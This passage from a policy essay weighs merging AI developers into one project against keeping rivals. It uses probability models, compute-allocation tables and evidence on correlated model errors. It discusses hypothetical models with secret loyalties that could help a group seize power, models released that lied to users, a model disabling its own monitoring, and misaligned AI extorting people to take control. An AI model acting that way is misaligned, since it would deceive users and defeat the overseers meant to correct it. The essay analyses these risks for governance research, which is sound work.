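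They also think that a single project could probably hide secret loyalties more easily, because fewer independent experts could expose them. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has trained it to serve a particular person or group while appearing to serve everyone. Such a model might behave normally until it had a chance to help that person or group seize power. In a single project, the people who built in the loyalty might also control the training records, the tests and the AI systems that help run the tests. A rival developer has its own staff, tools and models, which the conspirators would have to deceive or corrupt separately.

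This protection has limits. Rivals can usually test only a released model's ordinary answers, and a well-hidden loyalty may not show up in them. A rival whose models have the same flaw also has a reason to keep quiet, since publicity would invite questions about its own products. Outside researchers have less to lose by reporting a flaw, but few have a developer's resources.

The government is a weaker substitute for rival developers as a check on a project if it is closely involved with that project. Davidson and Hadshar expect the US government to work closely with AGI developers however many there are, but the president has limited attention to divide among them. With fewer projects, each will be more entangled with the government, and the government and the developers will be less able to restrain each other.

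A well-designed single project could have transparency rules, legal limits on its authority and companies competing to sell its models, but Davidson and Hadshar think these would be less robust than real competitors. A company that stops serving its customers loses them to someone else. A project's own rules work only if someone can enforce them, and by the time the project ignores them it may be too powerful for anyone to do so. For the same reason, they doubt that a single manager would keep paying for checks on the manager's own work.

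They think consolidation would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain about this and think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who thinks misalignment is much more likely could agree with them about power and still prefer a merger if it made misalignment less likely.

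### Bad news in a single hierarchy

People in a hierarchy may keep doubts to themselves even if nobody threatens them. One mechanism is what economists call an information cascade, which Zollman explains with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person in turn privately draws three marbles, then announces which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose three people have said red, and the fourth draws two blues and a red. The first speaker must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels or outweighs the fourth person's evidence, and the second speaker's announcement adds a little more support for red. So the fourth person says red, and so do those who follow. Everyone has reasoned correctly, but the evidence for blue never reaches the group.

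Laboratory experiments largely confirm that groups lose information in this way, although some participants trust their own draw, which helps the people after them. A safety review could lose information in the same way if the most senior people speak first.

Pressure to agree makes the problem worse. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes a model in which people share opinions rather than evidence and prefer to conform. When everyone is connected to one central person, their stated opinions reveal especially little about what they know. People with only a few connections are more likely to say what they think. The group reaches the truth in the long run, but the decision to release a model may come sooner.

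Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, adds that power itself can corrupt a project. Cotton-Barratt argues that people and organisations behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. A project powerful enough to ignore everyone else would escape that pressure. People would hide criticism from its leaders, whose picture of the world would grow less accurate. The project would also attract people who want power, and those willing to act unethically to get it would be more likely to rise.

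If one of several projects behaved badly, the others could punish it. Customers with a choice of suppliers could also demand strong evidence that a model had no secret loyalties. Cotton-Barratt calls the essay deliberately one-sided and acknowledges that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards and that a handful of projects could collude.

Today's companies are hierarchies too, and any of them can silence its own staff. Keeping developers separate limits the effect, because if one company's managers dismiss a warning, another company's staff can still act on it. An employee who loses the argument can also take their expertise to a competitor.

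### Similar methods and a missing race to the top

Two objections weaken this case without defeating it. First, the developers already use similar safety methods, so there may be little variety to protect. Second, critics of Davidson and Hadshar say they have seen no race to the top on safety. In their view, companies have shared little safety research that would help a competitor's products, several companies' safety policies are weak, and hardly any customers minded when OpenAI's safety team disappeared. Davidson replies that customers have had no selfish reason to care so far, but will have one when a misaligned product can harm them. This prediction depends on whether customers, or a regulator they trust, can tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

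A defender of separate developers can accept that their methods overlap heavily and still argue that they catch more flaws than a single reviewer would. Suppose three developers each miss 20 percent of flaws and share 40 percent of their misses. By the beta-factor formula, about 8 percent of flaws would get past all three. If a merger left only one effective reviewer, 20 percent would get through. A merged project could avoid much of this loss by keeping three teams that worked as separately as before, but it would have to stick to that choice when money or time ran short.

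Rivals can expose faults in each other's products even if no company competes to be the safest or sets the others a good example. To expose a rival's dangerous product, a company needs only to want the rival's customers, and it may want them while neglecting its own safety. Even one developer that took safety seriously could help by showing that a safer method was affordable, although one careless developer could also do great harm.

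The strongest reason for keeping even a little variety is that a merger is hard to undo. Separate companies can merge later if evidence shows that they should. To reverse a merger, a government would have to divide the computers and staff, repeal any law that kept newcomers out, and persuade the project's leaders to give up their power. Cotton-Barratt notes that those leaders would have an incentive to refuse, since keeping control preserves their options. The new companies would also start with the same base model and staff who had learned the same habits, so their blind spots could take years to diverge. However, if AGI arrives soon, the companies may not have time to merge before it does, and a government that waited for better evidence would have chosen separate developers by default.

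## The case for pooling safety work in one project

Supporters of a merger, like its critics, accept that nobody knows how to prevent misalignment in systems more capable than people. They argue that researchers working on the problem should at least be able to see what their colleagues have learned. These researchers work for competitors that keep their best models and many of their results secret. A single project could bring them together, do the capability work once and stop when its tests showed danger. Supporters also expect that fewer developers would mean fewer chances of a disaster, but the case for pooling doesn't depend on that.

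### Scarce researchers working for competitors

In 2025 roughly 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety, about twice as many as in 2022. Another 500 or so worked on policy and other non-technical questions. The field has probably grown since. These counts include academics and non-profit staff, so a merger of the American developers would bring together fewer people than the totals suggest. Developers don't use a common definition when they report safety staff, so the share of their workforce that works on safety is uncertain.

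Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6 percent of its AI research compute, the processing power used to train and run models, during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The figure is low for a developer that puts so much emphasis on safety. However, a week is a short sample, and some safety work, such as designing a test or reading a model's transcripts, needs little compute. Anthropic released the estimate as part of an effort to let the public follow what happens inside AI companies, and warned in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its numbers would shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites two higher targets, a 20 percent pledge by OpenAI in 2023 and a call by Bengio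 and colleagues for one-third.

Secrecy makes this small effort less productive. To look for a hidden goal inside a model, a researcher needs its weights, the numbers produced by training, and no company gives those to a competitor's staff. Companies also have little reason to publish methods that failed, so another team may spend months trying the same ones. In a merged team, everyone could test their methods on the strongest model and learn which ones had already failed on it.

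Companies can share some safety work without merging. In September 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the three companies had been working together for several weeks. But within days, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that a mutual testing deal had collapsed at the contract stage.

A merger could also spread good safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. Putting xAI's models under the safety team of a better-rated company would probably help, if that team kept its standards after the merger. A merger of American companies would not change safety practices at DeepSeek or Mistral.

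### Doing the capability work once

Frontier developers spend heavily on building similar models. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Part of that paid for running models for customers, which would still be needed after a merger. The rest paid for research and training that other companies are often doing too.

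How much a merger would help safety depends on how the merged project used the compute it saved. Suppose three equal companies each have 100 units of research compute a month and use 6 for safety and 94 for capabilities. Suppose also that their capability work is identical, an assumption that favors the merger. One project could then do all of that work with 94 units and have 188 left over. The last column of the table compares how much safety work is done by the time models reach a fixed level of capability, assuming that progress is proportional to compute.

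| Arrangement | Safety compute | Capability compute | Safety work done before the fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate companies | 18 in total | 94 each | 1.0 |
| Merger, all savings to safety | 206 | 94 | 11.4 |
| Merger, a third of all compute to safety | 100 | 200 | 2.6 |
| Merger, a tenth of savings to safety | 37 | 263 | 0.7 |
| Merger, no savings to safety | 18 | 282 | 0.3 |

Giving safety research a tenth of the compute saved by a merger would double its compute, because it starts with so little. But capability research would run almost three times as fast, so safety researchers would get less done before dangerous models arrived. Safety would need about 16 percent of the savings to keep up. Progress rises more slowly than compute, which lowers that figure, as does any duplication in the companies' existing safety work. Even so, a merger could leave safety research further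 behind without a rule setting its share of the savings.

A merger would also leave a lot of compute outside the merged project. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A newcomer could therefore find the chips for a rival project unless a law prevented it.

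### One threshold and time to pause

A company that promises to stop at a certain level of danger must expect its competitors to continue. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge never to train a model without adequate safety guarantees in advance. Frontier Voices records that its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is strong evidence for supporters of a merger, because Anthropic's founders had presented it as the careful alternative to OpenAI. Competition between the two companies has also sped up the whole industry. Without it, the boom in generative AI might not have come so soon, according to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026).

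Separate companies could agree on a common threshold, but antitrust law makes that risky. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a suit by four consumers who accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. A single project would have no domestic competitor to negotiate with. A regulator could also impose one threshold on several companies, so this advantage matters most if Congress is willing to create a project but not to regulate the industry.

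The philosopher William MacAskill combines the threshold with a lead over rivals in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He proposes that a coalition of democracies, including the United States, hold at least a temporary monopoly on developing AGI. He is concerned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. He thinks the ability to pause then, even for a few months at a time, could be hugely valuable. With a monopoly, the coalition could also ban particularly dangerous uses, speed up beneficial ones that earn little money, and protect its model weights more easily.

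MacAskill takes his design from Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough for most decisions. Releasing weights, deploying models and setting their basic goals would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Leaders of every founding member would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project could hire several companies to develop its models, so the monopoly need not mean a single technical team.

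The larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts in return for more control over when to stop. But using compute to widen the lead takes up what pooling was supposed to free for safety research. That compute isn't available for safety until the project pauses, so the benefit depends on a later decision to slow down.

Some of the extra time would come from the merger itself. If the leading American company is two months ahead of the next American company and eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer, it can pause for two months before someone overtakes it. If the American companies merged, the combined company could pause for eight.

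Pooled compute might or might not extend this lead further. Suppose the American project needs 24 more months to build AGI and the Chinese developer needs 32. If pooling made the Americans 20 percent faster, they would finish in 20 months, and their lead would grow from eight months to 12. If China responded with its own merger and gained the same 20 percent, it would finish in just under 27 months, and the American lead would shrink to less than seven, which is shorter than it was at the start. Davidson and Hadshar think such a response is plausible, and add that more bureaucracy, less innovation or a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could slow the American project.

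They also see a political obstacle to pausing. They most want a project to slow down between human-level and superintelligent AI, when safety research would be especially valuable. But a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it hard to stop then, however large its lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is similarly doubtful. It says a US national project could impose safeguards centrally, and it rates the risk of misuse as low under such a project and high under today's light regulation. But it rates the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases and recommends preparing for an international halt. These ratings are judgements, but they show that people can fear misalignment intensely without regarding a merger as the answer.

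A project far enough ahead to pause comfortably might also be far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. MacAskill describes his support for an international project as tentative. His main hesitations include concentrated power, poor decisions by a large bureaucracy, and how unusual the arrangement would be.

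### OpenAI's promise to step aside

Years before these proposals, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, had argued for the clause, according to Tech Brew's account of a *New Yorker* investigation.

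The idea has several advantages. Companies would try different methods while the outcome was open, then pool their people when one of them was about to succeed and racing was most dangerous. No government would have to choose the winner in advance. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and was close enough to success, its charter left the terms to "case-by-case agreements", and nothing obliged the rival to accept help.

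OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the promise, and its website still carries the charter. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which set out the company's current approach in April, does not repeat it. Altman now expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That would let every company keep its own project. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, takes the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. Altman promised to be transparent about changes to the company's principles, but did not explain this one.

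Relying on the clause would be unwise. In 2018 OpenAI was a small non-profit with little to lose by helping someone else. Desmarais reports that by April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were each worth about $800 billion. Stepping aside would therefore mean giving up one of the most valuable companies in the world. The rival most likely to qualify as safety-conscious is also OpenAI's fiercest competitor.

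### What merged research groups have produced

The pharmaceutical industry offers the most evidence on whether larger research organisations do better. Henderson and Cockburn's *Scale, scope, and spillovers* (1996) examined research programmes inside ten large drug companies and found that larger research efforts were more productive, partly because knowledge from one project helped others in the same company, as supporters of pooling would hope. However, the companies also learned from their competitors' research, which they could not do if the whole industry merged.

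Companies that grew by merging have done less well. *Mergers and innovation in big pharma* (Ornaghi, 2009) found that merged drug companies performed worse in research than similar companies that had stayed separate. *How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) found that patenting fell after European drug mergers, both in the merged companies and among their rivals.

The mergers may not have caused all of this decline. In *Mergers and acquisitions in the pharmaceutical and biotech industries*, Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson (2007) point out that large drug companies often merge because their patents are about to expire and they have few new products coming. After adjusting for this, they found that research spending changed about as much in merged companies as in others. Drug companies also merge to cut costs, while a government AI project might have more money than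 its parts had before.

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They called a paper disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the work it had built on, which suggests that it had replaced that work as a starting point. Small teams tended to produce disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it can't be explained simply by more original people preferring small teams.

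The finding by Wu and colleagues is a reason to be wary of one big team if preventing misalignment requires an idea nobody has had yet, but a big team may be what is needed if the work is mainly refining known methods on very large models. However, Wu and colleagues measured the number of people on a piece of work, not the size of their employer. A large organisation can contain many small teams, and Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a government project gives each safety agenda its own team.

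The closest precedent in AI is Google's April 2023 merger of Google Brain and DeepMind, two leading laboratories with separate staffs and research traditions, into Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that combining their talent and computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". The new laboratory announced its first Gemini models less than eight months later. The merger seems to have succeeded in ending duplicated capability work.

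The merger's effect on safety is harder to judge. Google DeepMind's main AGI safety team reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39 percent the previous year and by 37 percent so far that year. The whole field was growing, so the merger may not have contributed. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the laboratory had begun holding back some research papers to protect its competitive position. Outsiders therefore saw less of the laboratory's work, although researchers from the two merged groups could see more of each other's. Google was still racing OpenAI throughout, so its experience is weak evidence of how a monopoly would behave.

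A merged AI project might not keep all the researchers it was meant to bring together. MacAskill expects that some of the best American researchers would be reluctant to work for a government project or to put up with its security rules. He thinks they would be more willing to join one that several countries controlled.

### When a duplicated study is a replication

Ending duplication is a pure saving only if the second project would have taught nobody anything. That is mostly true when two companies pre-train similar models on similar data, at least as far as capabilities are concerned. But a second company's test of the same safety method may be informative, because it shows whether the first result was a fluke.

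*Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (Begley and Ellis, 2012) reported that scientists at the drug company Amgen had tried to confirm 53 landmark studies and succeeded with only six. A manager looking for savings could easily have dismissed these repeat studies as duplication.

Suppose that 30 percent of proposed safety methods work. A trial gives a good result for 80 percent of the methods that work and 10 percent of those that don't. The chance that a method works is 77 percent after one good result and 96 percent after a second, independent one. Cancelling the second trial would raise the risk of relying on a useless method from about 4 percent to 23 percent. The second trial reduces this risk less if both teams use the same flawed test.

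Supporters of pooling can fairly point to secrecy between companies. If one company tries to repeat another's result, fails and tells nobody, only that company benefits. A merged project could order replications and share the results with everyone. It would have to protect their funding from internal cuts, because a replication looks wasteful until it fails to reproduce a result. Competing companies sometimes repeat each other's work without being told to, because they don't trust each other.

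### Making the savings go to safety

A government would probably want to use the savings to move faster, since the 2024 recommendation of a Manhattan Project for AGI was about winning a race. Safety work would need a claim on resources that the project's leaders could not easily override.

OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge shows how weak a voluntary commitment can be. The compute was meant for a team working on controlling systems more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved that team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

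A legal minimum would be stronger, and there may be little reason to wait until researchers know which methods work. Gan models a developer that divides compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Among rules that give safety a constant share, setting the share before anyone knows how productive safety work will be is only slightly worse in the model than waiting to find out, unless that work also advances capabilities. Safety compute is also more useful early. If full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly near the start, reduces the chance to 51 percent. A 25 percent chance falls to 14 percent. These figures depend on an assumed relationship between safety research and danger, so they are better evidence for when safety compute helps most than for how much it helps.

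Gan's exception is serious. Training a model to follow instructions reliably can make it both safer and more useful, so people who want faster progress could call their work safety research. Funding it from a protected budget would satisfy the law and speed up the race.

Auditors could catch some of this. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job, including who ran it, on which model and for how many chip-hours, and that auditors check the records. In their illustration, slowing down means cutting capability research from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent. They consider basic logging too easy to cheat, but think stronger measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to confirm a cut of this size, but it might miss a diversion of a few percent of compute, which could be much of what safety researchers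 have.

A merger would simplify the audit by leaving one set of records instead of several. But more would depend on the auditors, because no competitor would be comparing the project's progress with its declared spending. Congress could improve the auditors' chances of success by fixing the share reserved for safety before handing over the companies' compute, while it could still refuse to do so. In the three-company example, reserving a third of all research compute would leave safety research well ahead of where it would have been without a merger, though capability research would also move about twice as fast.

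## Does more than one developer add risk or reduce it?

A merger leaves fewer developers that could cause a catastrophe, but also fewer that could find a way to prevent one or notice another developer's mistake. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether one developer's failure would harm everyone before others could respond. Both positions appear in an exchange about Davidson and Hadshar on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post.

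### Drawing from an urn

The critic, the reader who argued that strict licensing already amounts to centralised development, thinks more projects add risk. The argument borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, one of which might destroy civilisation. In the critic's version, each AGI built is a draw that may turn out aligned or misaligned. Better safety research lowers the share of dangerous balls, but as long as some remain, more projects mean more draws and a higher chance of drawing one. If each of five developers has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵).

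This would matter less if an aligned AI could counter a misaligned one. The critic doubts it can, because destroying is easier than protecting. People die easily, and a hostile AI could extort them by threatening their families. Engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons also seem to favour the attacker. An aligned AI that arrived three months before a misaligned one would therefore help little. The critic concedes that killing everyone with existing technology would be hard, but thinks extortion might be enough to take control.

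These are intuitions more than evidence. The critic points out, for example, that assassins have killed about 8 percent of US presidents. That shows attackers can sometimes reach one very well-guarded person, but the government survived each assassination.

The urn argument also depends less directly on the number of developers than on the number of AGI systems they build. A single project that builds ten systems in succession takes ten draws, as do five developers that build two each, and at 5 percent a draw both face a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. The advantage of a single project is that the decision to stop can be made in one place. The critic wants the project to inspect every ball, use any aligned AI for safety research, and draw again only when it is confident of the result. A merged project that kept building as fast as it could would get little of this benefit.

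### One responsible developer

Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, so going from one project to two or three might not be harmful overall. She was more worried about a misaligned AI with no equals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems.

Davidson went further and argued that one responsible developer could change the situation for everyone. It might find a way to align very capable systems and share it, produce convincing experimental evidence that standard training leads to AI that seeks power, or develop commercially viable safety practices that leave competitors without an excuse for not adopting them. Davidson wrote in late 2024, when there was almost no evidence that power-seeking arises by default, and thought that closing four of the five leading developers, chosen at random, would make finding such evidence meaningfully less likely.

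The critic found this plausible but not very likely. The critic estimated that a solution, if shared, would have a 75 percent chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for the evidence and 20 percent for the practices. The critic mainly doubted whether a company would share a solution, since that could mean giving valuable intellectual property to competitors. The evidence might also be unclear, and if it persuaded a government to stop the other developers, the result would still be a kind of centralisation.

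Davidson accepted that companies might not share a solution to alignment, but argued that a developer with an aligned AGI could still use it to test whether other systems were safe. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

The two returned to the subject after OpenAI released o3 in 2025. The critic had become somewhat more pessimistic about consumer pressure because several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and customers, including the critic, had used them anyway. Davidson agreed, but expected a typical government project to do little better. Other conversations had made Davidson more worried about racing, but he still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

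### Weakest links and best shots

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two kinds of public good that help explain this disagreement. With a weakest-link good, everyone's outcome depends on the worst contribution. His example is an imaginary island where each landowner builds a stretch of sea wall, and a flood reaches everyone through the lowest stretch. Only the best contribution counts for a best-shot good, as when several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit saves the city.

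The critic is mostly worried about weakest-link risk, in which one developer's failure harms everyone, while Davidson emphasises the best-shot benefit, in which one developer's success helps everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 40 percent chance of solving alignment. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92 percent (1 − 0.6⁵), but the chance that all five succeed is only 1 percent (0.4⁵). Having five developers is therefore much better than having one if a single solution is enough for everybody, but much worse if each developer has to find its own.

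The truth is probably between these extremes, because a solution may or may not spread. In 91 percent of cases in this example, some developers succeed and others fail. If a solution reaches the others in time with probability s, every developer ends up with one in roughly 1 + 91s percent of cases. This exceeds a single developer's 40 percent chance when s is above about 43 percent. If sharing a solution works 75 percent of the time, which is a generous reading of the critic's estimate, successful developers would have to share it in about 57 percent of cases to reach that threshold.

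Hirshleifer found that people contribute too little to both best-shot and weakest-link public goods, but that the shortfall is worse for best-shot goods because everyone can leave the job to whoever is best placed. With weakest-link goods, the problem is instead that nobody gains much by building a wall higher than the neighbour's. Similarly, a careful AI developer gains limited protection from its own care if a careless one can still cause a catastrophe.

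The theft of model weights is closer to a pure weakest-link problem, since a thief needs only one copy. The critic supposes that an attacker has a 50 percent chance of stealing from a single project, but only a 33 percent chance against each of three, because it has to divide its effort. Its chance of stealing from at least one of the three is then 70 percent. Hadshar answered that the number of projects matters less than whether each is secure enough, and expected that the US government could protect between two and five projects to a very high standard. A single project could also give spies more people to recruit, for example if three companies with 100 employees each became a government project with 1,000.

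### When similar developers are safer

Shared errors usually make a group of reviewers less reliable, as the redundancy formulas show, but they can reduce the risk that comes from having several developers. If each of five developers has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 23 percent when their errors are independent. It falls to 5 percent if they would all make the same errors.

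| Results of five developers | At least one causes a catastrophe | At least one solves alignment | All five solve alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 23% | 92% | 1% |
| Identical half the time, otherwise independent | 14% | 66% | 21% |
| Always identical | 5% | 40% | 40% |

A developer that fails to solve alignment may still hold its models back, so the chance of catastrophe and the chance of solving alignment don't add up to 100 percent.

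On this reasoning, it is fortunate that today's frontier developers train the same general kind of neural network on much the same internet text. This similarity also lets safety researchers concentrate on one type of system. The most worrying developer is then the one with the most unusual methods, even if it isn't the most advanced. If four developers are identical and a fifth is completely different, the chance of catastrophe is almost 10 percent, nearly twice what it would be without the fifth. Secrecy may add to the danger by letting developers' methods diverge.

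The argument that each additional developer adds another chance of a dangerous system is correct, but it doesn't support a merger. Five identical developers are as dangerous as one, so merging them doesn't reduce the risk. The argument for merging is strongest when developers differ, which is also when they are most likely to find different solutions and notice each other's faults. A fifth developer unlike the other four adds a separate danger, but it may also be the only one able to recognise a flaw that the others share.

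Similarity is also less attractive if a catastrophe can be contained, because developers whose systems are still sound could help to respond. When one developer's system fails, the other four are all sound 81 percent of the time if failures are independent, but none are sound if failures are identical. Hadshar's preference for a world with several powerful AI systems therefore depends on the systems being different enough not to fail together.

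Having several developers creates a problem called the unilateralist's curse, even if their models are identical. When several people can each take the same risky step, the most optimistic of them is likely to take it. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models and each has an 80 percent chance of recognising the danger. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases its model is 67 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single developer. The critic treats this as separate from the urn argument because it comes from differing judgements about a risk rather than from taking several risks. A regulator with the power to block a release could reduce the problem without a merger.

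### Rivals as hazards and as checks

A simple model can combine the extra danger from each developer with the chance that its rivals catch a failure. Suppose that n developers each have a chance q of a potentially catastrophic failure, and that each rival independently has a chance c of catching it before it does serious harm. A failure goes uncaught only if all n − 1 rivals miss it, so the expected number of uncaught failures is

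n · q · (1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹

If each developer has a small chance q of causing a catastrophic failure, and a rival would catch that failure with probability c, then the chance of a catastrophe is q with one developer and about 2q(1 − c) with two. A second developer doubles the number of possible failures, so it reduces the danger only if c is greater than one half.

A third developer reduces the danger further only if c is above one third, but for a fourth, c need only be above one quarter, because each newcomer adds proportionally less danger and checks every developer already there. The table gives expected uncaught failures per 100 cases when q is 5 percent. In the last column, each rival still catches 60 percent of failures, but a fifth of all failures can't be detected by any rival.

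| Developers | c = 20% | c = 40% | c = 60% | c = 60%, a fifth invisible to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 6.0 |

If each rival has a 40 percent chance of catching a developer's failure (c = 40 percent), two developers are more dangerous than one, but four are safer than either. Five separate companies are safer than one merged project if c is above about 33 percent, compared with 50 percent for two companies. These results assume that rivals miss different failures. If they share blind spots, additional developers soon stop improving detection but still add danger.

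Shared blind spots could also explain why Davidson ranked two projects above both one and six. The last column can produce this ranking, but the basic formula can't, because under it six developers are safer than two whenever two are safer than one. Davidson mentioned racing, which could have the same effect, but only if it were extreme. With c at 60 percent and no shared blind spots, each of six racing developers would have to be about 13 times as likely to fail as each of two.

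### Racing, pooling and unequal developers

The model assumes that a merger changes only the number of developers. In fact it would probably also change how likely each one is to fail. Racing makes separate developers more dangerous, and pooling safety staff might make a merged project less so. If the merged project's chance of failure is q₁ and that of each of two separate developers is q₂, keeping them separate is safer when

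c > 1 − q₁ / 2q₂

If racing and the loss of pooled expertise make each of two separate developers twice as likely to fail as a merged project, they must catch 75 percent of each other's failures to be as safe as the merged project. If the merged project is instead one and a half times as likely to fail as each separate developer, perhaps because it standardises on a bad method or silences its critics, catching 25 percent is enough. If it is more than twice as likely to fail, two separate developers are safer even if they never catch a failure.

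Differences between developers matter as much. Suppose that a careful developer has a 2 percent chance of failure and a careless one has a 10 percent chance. If they merge under the careful developer's standards, the risk is 2 percent, and separate developers would have to catch 83 percent of each other's failures to match that. If they merge under the careless developer's standards, the risk is 10 percent, and separate developers would have to catch only 17 percent. The case for merging them therefore depends heavily on whose managers end up in charge. Careless developers may also be worse at checking others, which makes separation less attractive than these figures suggest.

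One reader of Davidson and Hadshar thought that the number of projects might hardly matter. If AI is likely to escape human control, or if the step from human-level to superhuman AI is short, the outcome depends entirely on the quality of the project that reaches superhuman AI first. Later projects would neither raise nor lower the risk. Competition would still matter before that point, because it affects which project is first and how careful it is.

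The model also leaves out the pace of development. Another reader of Davidson and Hadshar expected centralisation to slow progress greatly, which would mean fewer draws each year and more time for safety research. The reader gave the example of nuclear fusion. Many groups were trying different designs in the 1960s, but government money then went mostly to tokamaks, large ring-shaped machines that confine hot gas with magnets, and progress became very slow. Others objected that fusion needed better magnets and electronics, so the difficulty may have caused the centralisation rather than the other way round. Davidson did not want a slowdown caused by bureaucracy, because bureaucracy would also make the project less competent at reducing risk.

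### Whether rivals can act in time

The most important assumption is about c, the chance that a rival catches a failure. To do so, the rival has to notice the failure in time and then persuade or force someone to stop it. If each step succeeds 70 percent of the time, c is 49 percent (0.7²), just too low for a second developer to reduce the danger. How often rivals notice each other's failures is an empirical question, but even if they always noticed, that would not help with a failure that did its damage within hours.

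Davidson and the critic come closest to agreeing on how the balance changes over time. Davidson thinks that at current levels of capability, and for the next few years, the benefit of one good developer far outweighs the harm from one bad one. Once AI is superhuman, he says, this could easily reverse, because such a system might design weapons that could end the world. In the model, c would fall as systems became more capable. Other developers' AI might also get better at spotting danger, which would slow the fall, but only if those systems were aligned and people acted on their warnings.

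Someone who accepts Davidson's timing could favour separate developers now and a merger later, shortly before failures become too fast to catch. That would preserve the variety of approaches while mistakes are survivable and leave fewer chances for a mistake once they no longer are. But it would be hard to know when to merge the companies. Failures that rivals catch in time don't show how close the industry is to one that they can't, and a government that waited for the first uncaught failure would act too late. It would have to rely on capability tests, such as whether a model could disable its own monitoring or help design a weapon. It would also need the legal authority to merge the companies before any model passed those tests.

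## Do separately built AI models make the same mistakes?

If models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already fail on the same problems, replacing them with one project's models would remove little independence. On ordinary questions, they fail together far more often than chance predicts, and two models from one company are only slightly more alike in their mistakes than two from different companies. Dangerous behaviour such as sabotage seems to vary more between developers.

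### Agreeing on the wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on three datasets. Two come from leaderboards that score models on multiple-choice exam questions, one run by Stanford (HELM) and the other by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. For the third, the researchers had models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and rated a quarter of the pairs themselves for comparison.

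Two good models agree on most answers because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at exam questions that both models got wrong, and measured how often the models chose the same wrong answer. For the résumés, they measured the correlation between the models' deviations from the human ratings.

| | Helm | Hugging Face | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 | 20 |
| Questions or résumé-job pairs | 14,042 | 12,032 | 1,800 |
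| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% | – |
| Expected from random guessing | 33% | 13% | – |
| Effect of sharing a company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points | +0.02 in correlation, not significant |
| Effect of both models being more accurate | +13.6 points | +5.0 points | +0.09 in correlation |

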